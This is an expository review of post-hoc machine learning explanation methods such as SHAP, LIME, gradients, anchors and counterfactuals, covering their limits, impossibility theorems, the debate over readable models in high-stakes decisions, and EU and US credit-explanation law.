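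With many features, random points may miss the places where the explanation fails. One version of the program therefore samples points around several random centres, repeatedly drops the half of the centres where the explanation holds best, and samples more points around the rest.

With plain random sampling, the chance of missing a serious failure is at most about e^(−QF), where Q is the number of model runs and F is the share of the region where the explanation is nearly as bad as at its worst point. If F is 1%, 1,000 runs reduce this chance to at most about 1 in 22,000. If F is one in a million, even 10,000 runs leave it at up to 99%. The user doesn't know F and has to estimate it from the same samples, and that estimate is least reliable when the bad area is small.

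On an artificial function with 1,000 features and a known answer, all three versions came within about 10% of the correct width after 10,000 runs. They took between 0.6 and 14 seconds, while an adapted general-purpose search program took almost five minutes.

On real data, LIME's regions were typically much wider than SHAP's. SHAP usually matches the prediction exactly at the explained case, where LIME is often less accurate, but LIME stays above the threshold farther from the case. For one loan applicant, LIME missed the threshold even at the explained case and so had no region, while SHAP had one. The threshold was lenient, since it allowed errors of up to 0.25 on predictions between 0 and 1.

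Wide regions allow explanations to be reused. On credit data, Dhurandhar and colleagues used LIME to explain the predictions for some applicants and reused those explanations for the others, whom they counted as covered by the certified regions. This cut the number of model runs by about 80%. But they counted an applicant as covered if the most important 60% of the features fell inside the region, even if the rest did not.

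They also compared each certified explanation with explanations computed separately for other applicants. Inside the region, the two shared 85% of their top five features, compared with 77% outside it. The rank correlation was 0.74 inside and 0.61 outside. Even inside the region, an applicant's own explanation could rank the features differently from the certified one.

### Why a SHAP value does not describe nearby cases

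SHAP is local in a different sense, because it compares the case with background data that may be far from it. A model with one feature x, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shows how this matters when someone asks about a small change.

Suppose a model is f(x) = x and the case to explain is x = 0.75. The average prediction is 0.5, so the SHAP value is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. A second model is the same except that it predicts 1.5 − x when x is between 0.7 and 0.8. Its prediction at 0.75 is still 0.75 and its average prediction is still 0.5, so the SHAP value is again 0.25. But raising x to 0.79 raises the first model's prediction to 0.79 and lowers the second's to 0.71.

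Conversely, the SHAP value can change when the model near the case does not. If the original model returned 0 for every x below 0.5, its average prediction would fall to 0.375 and the SHAP value would rise to 0.375.

### The theorem for complete and linear attributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) generalises this kind of example to every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

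Suppose a user relies only on the attribution to decide whether a prediction rises or falls as one feature increases slightly. Any rule for deciding has one success rate on models where the prediction rises and another on models where it falls, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. The theorem shows that these two rates cannot add up to more than 100%. Tossing a coin already reaches that limit, with 50% for each, as does always answering "rises", with 100% and 0%. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours, such as changing and staying constant.

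The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary around the case, and some of the background data lie outside the small interval the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that combine the behaviour in question inside that interval with a simple function, made of two linear pieces, outside it.

Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption. Linear models do not, and for them attributions can reveal the slopes.

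The proof shows how to construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the case and any chosen attribution. In the one-feature example, suppose f(x) = x between 0.7 and 0.8 and equals a constant c everywhere else. The average prediction is then 0.9c + 0.075, so the SHAP value at x = 0.75 is 0 if c is 0.75 and 0.675 if c is 0. Replacing x with 1.5 − x inside the interval reverses the slope but changes neither SHAP value.

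A SHAP value of zero therefore doesn't show that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite the example of Liu and colleagues, who analysed cancer drug trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that such values don't guarantee that conclusion, though the conclusion may still be correct.

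Gradients avoid this problem because they depend only on the model's behaviour at the explained case. For small enough changes, they always distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one, while SHAP and integrated gradients can fail to do so however small the change. This finding about SHAP and integrated gradients goes further than the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that failure occurs somewhere but not necessarily near the explained case.

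### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested networks trained in the usual way on five tabular data sets and three of small images. They trained ten networks on each data set and picked 20 test cases. For each case, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They checked how well the attributions predicted whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

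SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but no method did so on images. The researchers suspect this is because the networks trained on tables were simpler. The image tests used single pixels as features, so their results may not apply to whole regions of a picture.

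The test of direction also put SHAP at a disadvantage, because it used only the sign and size of the attribution. In the model f(x) = x, where x averages 0.5, a case at x = 0.25 has a SHAP value of −0.25, although raising x raises the prediction. The sign shows whether the feature's current value pushes the prediction above or below the average, so SHAP would fail this test on many cases even for a linear model. A user who also knew that 0.25 was below average could work out the correct direction. This may also be why integrated gradients did better with every feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, since no feature can then be below its baseline. The poor results are good evidence against reading SHAP values as advice on which way to change a feature, but weaker evidence that they contain no information about nearby cases.

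The researchers instead propose running the model on the changed inputs. One run with the loan applicant's debt set to 0 shows that clearing the debt would give an output of 60. Harder questions need more runs. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels together, each by up to 5%, can move the output by more than 1%. If the model's output never changes faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

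### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask more broadly whether an explanation narrows down the model's behaviour at all. The user starts with a class of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees. The model's prediction for a case rules out every function that gives a different prediction for that case, and the explanation may rule out more. The researchers call the explanation informative if, on some randomly drawn sets of inputs, the remaining functions can produce fewer combinations of predictions than before.

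Ruling out a few functions is not enough. The gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, so a zero gradient excludes only trees that split exactly at the case. The remaining trees can still produce the same predictions on any random sample.

The loan applicant's SHAP values, by contrast, are informative. Suppose the applicant knows the score of 30, the SHAP values of +12.5 and −12.5, and that the four kinds of applicant are equally common. If an applicant with only a debt scores t, the SHAP formula leaves just one possibility for each of the others:

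- An applicant with only a job scores t + 50.
- An applicant with neither scores 40 − 2t.

The true model has t = 10, but the applicant cannot learn this from the explanation. Without a limit on the scores, clearing the debt could still change the applicant's score by any amount. If the applicant also knows that scores run from 0 to 100, t must be between 0 and 20, so clearing the debt must add between 20 and 40 points. Before the explanation, the change could have been anything from −30 to +70.

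Günther and colleagues prove that what the user knows about the model matters in much the same way for more realistic classes of functions:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one with limited slopes | The slopes are limited and so is the rate at which they change |
| SHAP, marginal averaging | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
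| Anchor | A tree of any depth, if precision is below 100% | The tree's depth is limited, or precision is exactly 100% |
| Counterfactual | Any tree, continuous function or differentiable function | The tree's depth is limited, or no closer input changes the decision |

The result for gradients matches the error bound above. If nothing limits how fast the slope changes, a function can have the reported slope at the case and bend away immediately. Dhurandhar and colleagues show that a limit on the slopes alone does give a radius within which the explanation holds. If the model changes by at most l per unit of distance and the explanation has slope α, the explanation is accurate to within ε up to a distance of ε / (|α| + l). But a flat line that repeats the prediction is accurate to within ε up to a greater distance, ε / l, so the gradient adds nothing to the radius that l alone provides.

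SHAP values depend on the average prediction and on predictions for inputs that share at least one feature value with the case. With continuous features, a random input almost never shares an exact value with the case, so a deep enough tree can match the case's SHAP values and still give any predictions on a random sample. This holds even for sums of one-feature trees, where SHAP correctly measures each feature's contribution. The proof doesn't cover yes/no features, whose values many cases share, which is why the loan example gives a different result.

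If a counterfactual is the closest input with a different decision, then every closer input must get the same decision as the explained case, without further assumptions. Programs used in practice search for a close counterfactual but don't guarantee that it is the closest. Similarly, anchors usually aim for a precision of 95%, so some inputs that meet an anchor's conditions may get a different decision.

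The negative results for these unlimited classes still hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that any imperfect anchors do not overlap. Günther and colleagues consider explanations useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. In high-stakes uses, they want explanations to come with further facts about the model, such as how quickly its predictions can change.

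### Explaining a region instead of a case

Another approach is to explain a group of cases that the model treats alike. In the loan model, two groups are enough to describe the effect of having a job, which is 20 points for applicants with a debt and 40 for those without.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, explain why an ordinary SHAP value does not respect such groups. Their example has six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The model returns x₁ + x₂ if x₆ is zero or negative, and x₃ + x₄ otherwise.

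For a case with a negative x₆, the model does not use x₃. But SHAP also averages over coalitions where x₆ is missing and half of the values filled in for it are positive. In half of the random orders, x₃ is added before x₆, so its SHAP value is ½ × ½ × x₃ = x₃/4. Likewise, x₁ gets 3x₁/4. If x₁ is 0.2 and x₃ is 0.8, the unused x₃ gets 0.2, more than the 0.15 for x₁, which the model does use.

Their method, R-LOCO, works as follows:

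1. Train one model with all the features, and another without each feature in turn.
2. For each case, record how much worse the prediction becomes when each feature is missing.
3. Group cases for which these numbers are similar.
4. Assign a new case to the group whose members are closest to it, and use the group's average numbers as the explanation.

They tested it on artificial models where the features used for each case were known, leaving out features such as x₆ that only select the formula. The table shows the share of the features in use that each method ranked at the top:

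| Model | R-LOCO | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 97% | 41% | 53% |
| With curved effects | 86% | 30% | 43% |
| With interactions | 67% | 44% | 44% |

SHAP's 41% on the first model is surprisingly low. Ranking x₁ to x₅ by the size of their exact SHAP values would find about 80% of the features in use. Estimation errors or details of the scoring probably account for much of the gap, so R-LOCO's true advantage on this model may be smaller than the table shows.

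On real data, the researchers used a deletion test that replaced features with zeros. R-LOCO identified the important features in diabetes data better than all the other methods. On Californian house prices, it was best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better after that.

R-LOCO depends on finding good groups. It fails in Amoukou and Brunel's example of a model that returns x₂ when x₁ is zero or positive and −x₂ otherwise. Raising x₂ has opposite effects in the two groups, but leaving it out causes the same squared error in both, so the method cannot separate them. Recording the direction of each error as well solves this. Even then, R-LOCO's final numbers measure how much the predictions rely on a feature, not whether increasing it would help.

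### Worst cases and trained models

One could reply that the impossibility theorems concern the worst function in a class, and that training may rarely produce anything like it. For example, few lenders would end up with a model whose slope reverses only between 0.7 and 0.8, where an applicant happens to be.

Under Günther and colleagues' strict definition, an anchor with 99% precision can count as uninformative, because a deep tree could put all the exceptions where the sampled inputs fall. Yet someone who used the anchor to predict the model's decision for a random case it covers would be right 99% of the time. The researchers hope to extend their framework to conclusions that are very likely but not certain.

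Bilodeau and colleagues try to answer the reply by looking at averages. They draw a from a standard normal distribution and explain the model axⁿ − x at x = 1. For n = 2, the slope at that point is 2a − 1. If the background values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the SHAP value is 0.4a − 1. The two have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time.

The paper gives a general range of 25% to 50% for how often the signs disagree, but this range requires the background values to average 0, which the paper's stated conditions omit. With a single baseline at 0.8, which meets the stated conditions, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. How often SHAP misleads therefore depends heavily on the background data, even in a simple class of models.

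The reply is partly right, since the theorems do not show how often explanations mislead people about real models. But it relies on the assumption that the model is well behaved, and the explanation itself provides no evidence for that. The measured regions provide some evidence, and they show that explanations of trained models can hold well beyond a single case. How far they hold varies between cases, so a lender would have to measure it for each applicant. An applicant who cannot run the model has to rely on the lender to measure it.

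## The dispute over high-stakes use, 2019 to 2026

A lender that has to measure how far each explanation holds might find it simpler to use a model that needs no separate explanation. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes the best-known case for using such models. The essay appeared in a journal in 2019, and researchers still argue about it.

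### Rudin's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. An explanation that matched a model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. An explanation that is simpler than the model is therefore wrong somewhere.
3. When the data are tables of meaningful features, readable models are often as accurate as complicated ones.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore rest on readable models.

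If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a user usually can't tell whether a given case is among the other 10%. An explanation can also reproduce the model's predictions while using different features from the model. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, the reoffending score, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

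Rudin's main example for step 3 is a model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Long questionnaires are also more prone to mistakes, since if each of 130 answers has a 1% chance of a typing error, 73% of questionnaires contain at least one. But Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be readable if its owner published it, so the comparison is more relevant to trade secrets than to complicated models.

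Rudin also argues that accurate, readable models are likely to exist in many fields. A limited data set usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large and varied collection of them probably includes a simple one. This abundance of good models also makes feature rankings change when a developer retrains.

### How much of a model an explanation conveys

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured step 2. They turned each explanation into one curve per feature, added up the curves, and compared the sum with the model's predictions for new cases. On 13 real data sets, the average fit (R²) was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for accumulated local effects, 0.70 for partial dependence and 0.54 for LIME. LIME's low score came largely from the size of its coefficients, since rescaling its curves raised the fit to 0.76.

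A sum of separate curves cannot represent an interaction, so some of the shortfall is unavoidable. The best such sum for the loan model is 25 + 30a − 20b, which scores 0.93.

These results support step 2 for explanations that stand in for the whole model, but the step does not apply to narrower statements. For example, "Clearing this applicant's debt would add 30 points" is much simpler than the loan model and still exactly right. An approximation can also be useful if its user knows roughly how large the error is, as with the measured regions around a case.

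### Whether readable models are as accurate

Selbæk and Hammer also tested predictions against real outcomes. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Four kinds of complex model averaged 0.917, an interpretable model that adds up one smooth curve per feature scored 0.900, and a plain linear model scored 0.883.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reported an even smaller difference. Its readable model, an explainable boosting machine (EBM), adds up curves for single features and surfaces for pairs. The EBM scored 0.8430, and the best complicated model, a pretrained network called TabICL, scored 0.8440. The EBM processed data on 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

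Readable models do worse in comparisons across many tasks. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the autumn 2026 leaderboard of TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 data sets that ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on one of the networks in the ranking, a method with a 400-point lead is expected to win 91% of the time. The third column below applies the same formula to each method's lead over the EBM.

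| Method | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained network) | 1,626 | 89% | 12% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 70% | 17% |
| EBM (readable) | 1,254 | | 21% |
| Linear model (readable) | 988 | 18% | 34% |

The top entry, Kumo-Tabular, had a rating of 1,957. Elo counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so the last column better shows the size of the gap. Boosted trees led the EBM only modestly, but pretrained networks, which did not exist in this form when Rudin wrote, led it by more.

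Step 3 is therefore true of some tasks and false of others, so a developer has to check. Rudin proposed two legal rules. One would ban a complicated model from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. The other would only require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The second suits this evidence well, because it would show how much accuracy, if any, a readable model loses in each case.

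It is also unclear whether all these models are readable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces an EBM learns for pairs of features are often too irregular to check against knowledge of the subject. Koike's alternative restricts each surface to a simple hill-like shape. On six data sets, it matched standard models built from single-feature curves and came close to those with unrestricted surfaces.

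Readable models can also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that readable models need more computing and expert time, but considers the extra effort worthwhile to avoid flawed high-stakes decisions.

### Debugging, and models without a readable version

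A common reply to Rudin is that explanations can be useful for debugging even if some are wrong, because a wrong one wastes only some of the developer's time, while a correct one may expose a serious flaw. Rudin's essay gives the example of a network for reading chest x-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the problem, but warns that a developer with a separate explanation has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

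The other main reply is that many current models have no readable equivalent. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as the head of a typical blue jay, and are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. But nobody has built a comparable version of a large language model.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and eight colleagues, including Rudin, grant this point in *Position* (2026), a paper presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They still prefer readable models where these are feasible, but say that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for language models. Rudin's case is therefore strongest for tables of data, which most credit and medical risk scores are based on. The outlook for other models is less reassuring, since Günther and colleagues conjecture that local explanations can be useful for every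 case only if the model is already simple.

### Explanations as statistics

Rudin suggested that researchers call these outputs "summary statistics" rather than "explanations". Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) base their position in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* on the same comparison. An average reduces thousands of incomes to one number, and SHAP values similarly reduce a complicated function to a few numbers. People accept that an average leaves out the individual incomes because they know what it measures.

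In their view, an explanation is useful only if it clearly relates to a question someone wants to ask. Counterfactuals meet this condition because they show what would need to change to get a different prediction, and anchors meet it too. Attributions do not, because many methods meant to show which features are important give very different answers.

The comparison also suggests that a bank checking whether its model is fair should calculate a measure of fairness rather than look for a small SHAP value for a protected feature. Users need training too, since scientists regularly misread even p-values, which have a precise definition.

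Their verdict on attributions seems too broad. Because the methods disagree, they cannot all measure the same thing, but each may still measure something definite. For the loan applicant, the gradient gives the effect of a small change in each feature, and SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction among the features. The problem is that both usually appear under the heading "importance", with no statement of what each one measures.

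### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

Having a choice of methods does little harm when a developer is looking for bugs, because everyone wants the most helpful answer. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) point out that a bank and a rejected applicant have opposing interests. The applicant may want grounds to contest the decision, and the bank wants to avoid a challenge. The bank also chooses the explanation method, its settings, the background data and, within limits, the model.

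In the loan model, if the baseline is an applicant with a debt and no job, the applicant with a debt and a job gets +20 for the job and 0 for the debt. A lender that would rather not discuss debts could choose this baseline and send this explanation, which would be correct even though the debt is the reason for the refusal.

With real data, there are many more possible explanations. Bordt and colleagues explained one person's predicted income with four methods, which gave clearly different results about which features mattered most. On a German credit data set, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. Changing the model also changed the explanations. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression. On diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but even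 in those cases their SHAP values could differ considerably. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately.

An independent examiner may not solve the problem. The examiner needs to run the model to check that an explanation matches it. Bordt and colleagues argue that the examiner could then ignore the explanation and test the model directly, for example for discrimination. This is a strong argument for giving examiners access to the model, but an explanation can still suggest which of many possible tests to run first, especially if the examiner chooses the explanation method.

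Bordt and colleagues concluded that society must either give the owner of a complicated model some discretion or forbid the model. They expected readable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research testing this.

### What the law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. It might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, but not to supply a complicated formula.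 If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people to get an explanation from whoever uses certain high-risk AI systems in decisions about them, including systems that score creditworthiness. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must clearly describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

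Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal would not change the date of Article 86, but it would postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful how much an applicant could rely on the article before those rules apply.

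In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected credit applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision. Lenders cannot just tell them that their score was too low. Under the official commentary, the reasons may concern only factors the scoring system actually used. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose them. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who scored just high enough to pass.

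Both methods resemble SHAP with different background data. If the loan model's pass mark is 50, they agree on the main reason for each rejection. The most negative SHAP values could therefore help a lender choose the reasons for a US notice, although the lender would still have to put them into words. Conditional averaging would be risky because it can assign a nonzero SHAP value to a feature that the model never uses.

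A list of SHAP values alone probably would not satisfy the European court. The loan applicant could infer from the debt's SHAP value of −12.5 that paying off the debt would still leave the score too low, at 42.5, when the lender would then accept the application. A counterfactual shows directly that paying off the debt would be enough, which is much closer to the information the court described.

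### The 2026 position paper

Moshkovitz and colleagues blame the field's problems on researchers inventing methods before deciding what an explanation should achieve. They had a language model answer 20 yes/no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods, 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve, and 11% included user studies. The team checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%.

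These figures cover more than post-hoc methods. The language model classed about half of the papers as mainly about readable models and only a quarter as mainly about post-hoc explanations. The survey also left out conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

The authors also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods:

- 70.6% had used attribution methods, and between them they named 16 different ones.
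- 52.9% chose a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it.
- 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.
- 23.5% had not checked whether their explanations were correct.

Even so, about three quarters said the methods had helped significantly or moderately. Most respondents worked at universities, and people who found the methods useful may have been more likely to reply. Only three of the 34 had used explanations to comply with regulations, so the survey provides little evidence about the legal uses that worry critics most. Another nine people had used only readable models, and all of them reported significant or moderate help, but the group is too small for a firm comparison.

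The paper recommends that researchers state what an explanation is for and who will use it, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test explanations with people doing the intended task. Automated quality scores should count only if they predict success at that task. An explanation meant to support action should also specify what its user can change. A doctor, for example, may need to flag a bad rule but be unable to retrain the model.

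The paper answers three objections. One is that existing methods are too flawed to build a theory on. The paper replies that foundations include clear goals and tests for future methods as well as theorems about existing ones. Another is that quick experiments help practitioners sooner. The paper accepts this but predicts that clear principles will save more work in the long run.

The most serious objection is that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, long before anyone had a theory of it. The paper replies that deep learning researchers could see their progress because predictions became more accurate, while explanation research has no comparable measure. Studies of existing quality scores support this reply. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and found that two common scores, which favour explanations that credit only a few features, were higher for the damaged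 versions. In the audit with fraud analysts, no score was positively associated with how clear reviewers found an explanation. Selbæk and Hammer's own test does detect the damage, but it measures how well an explanation reproduces a model's predictions, not whether it helps anyone make a decision.
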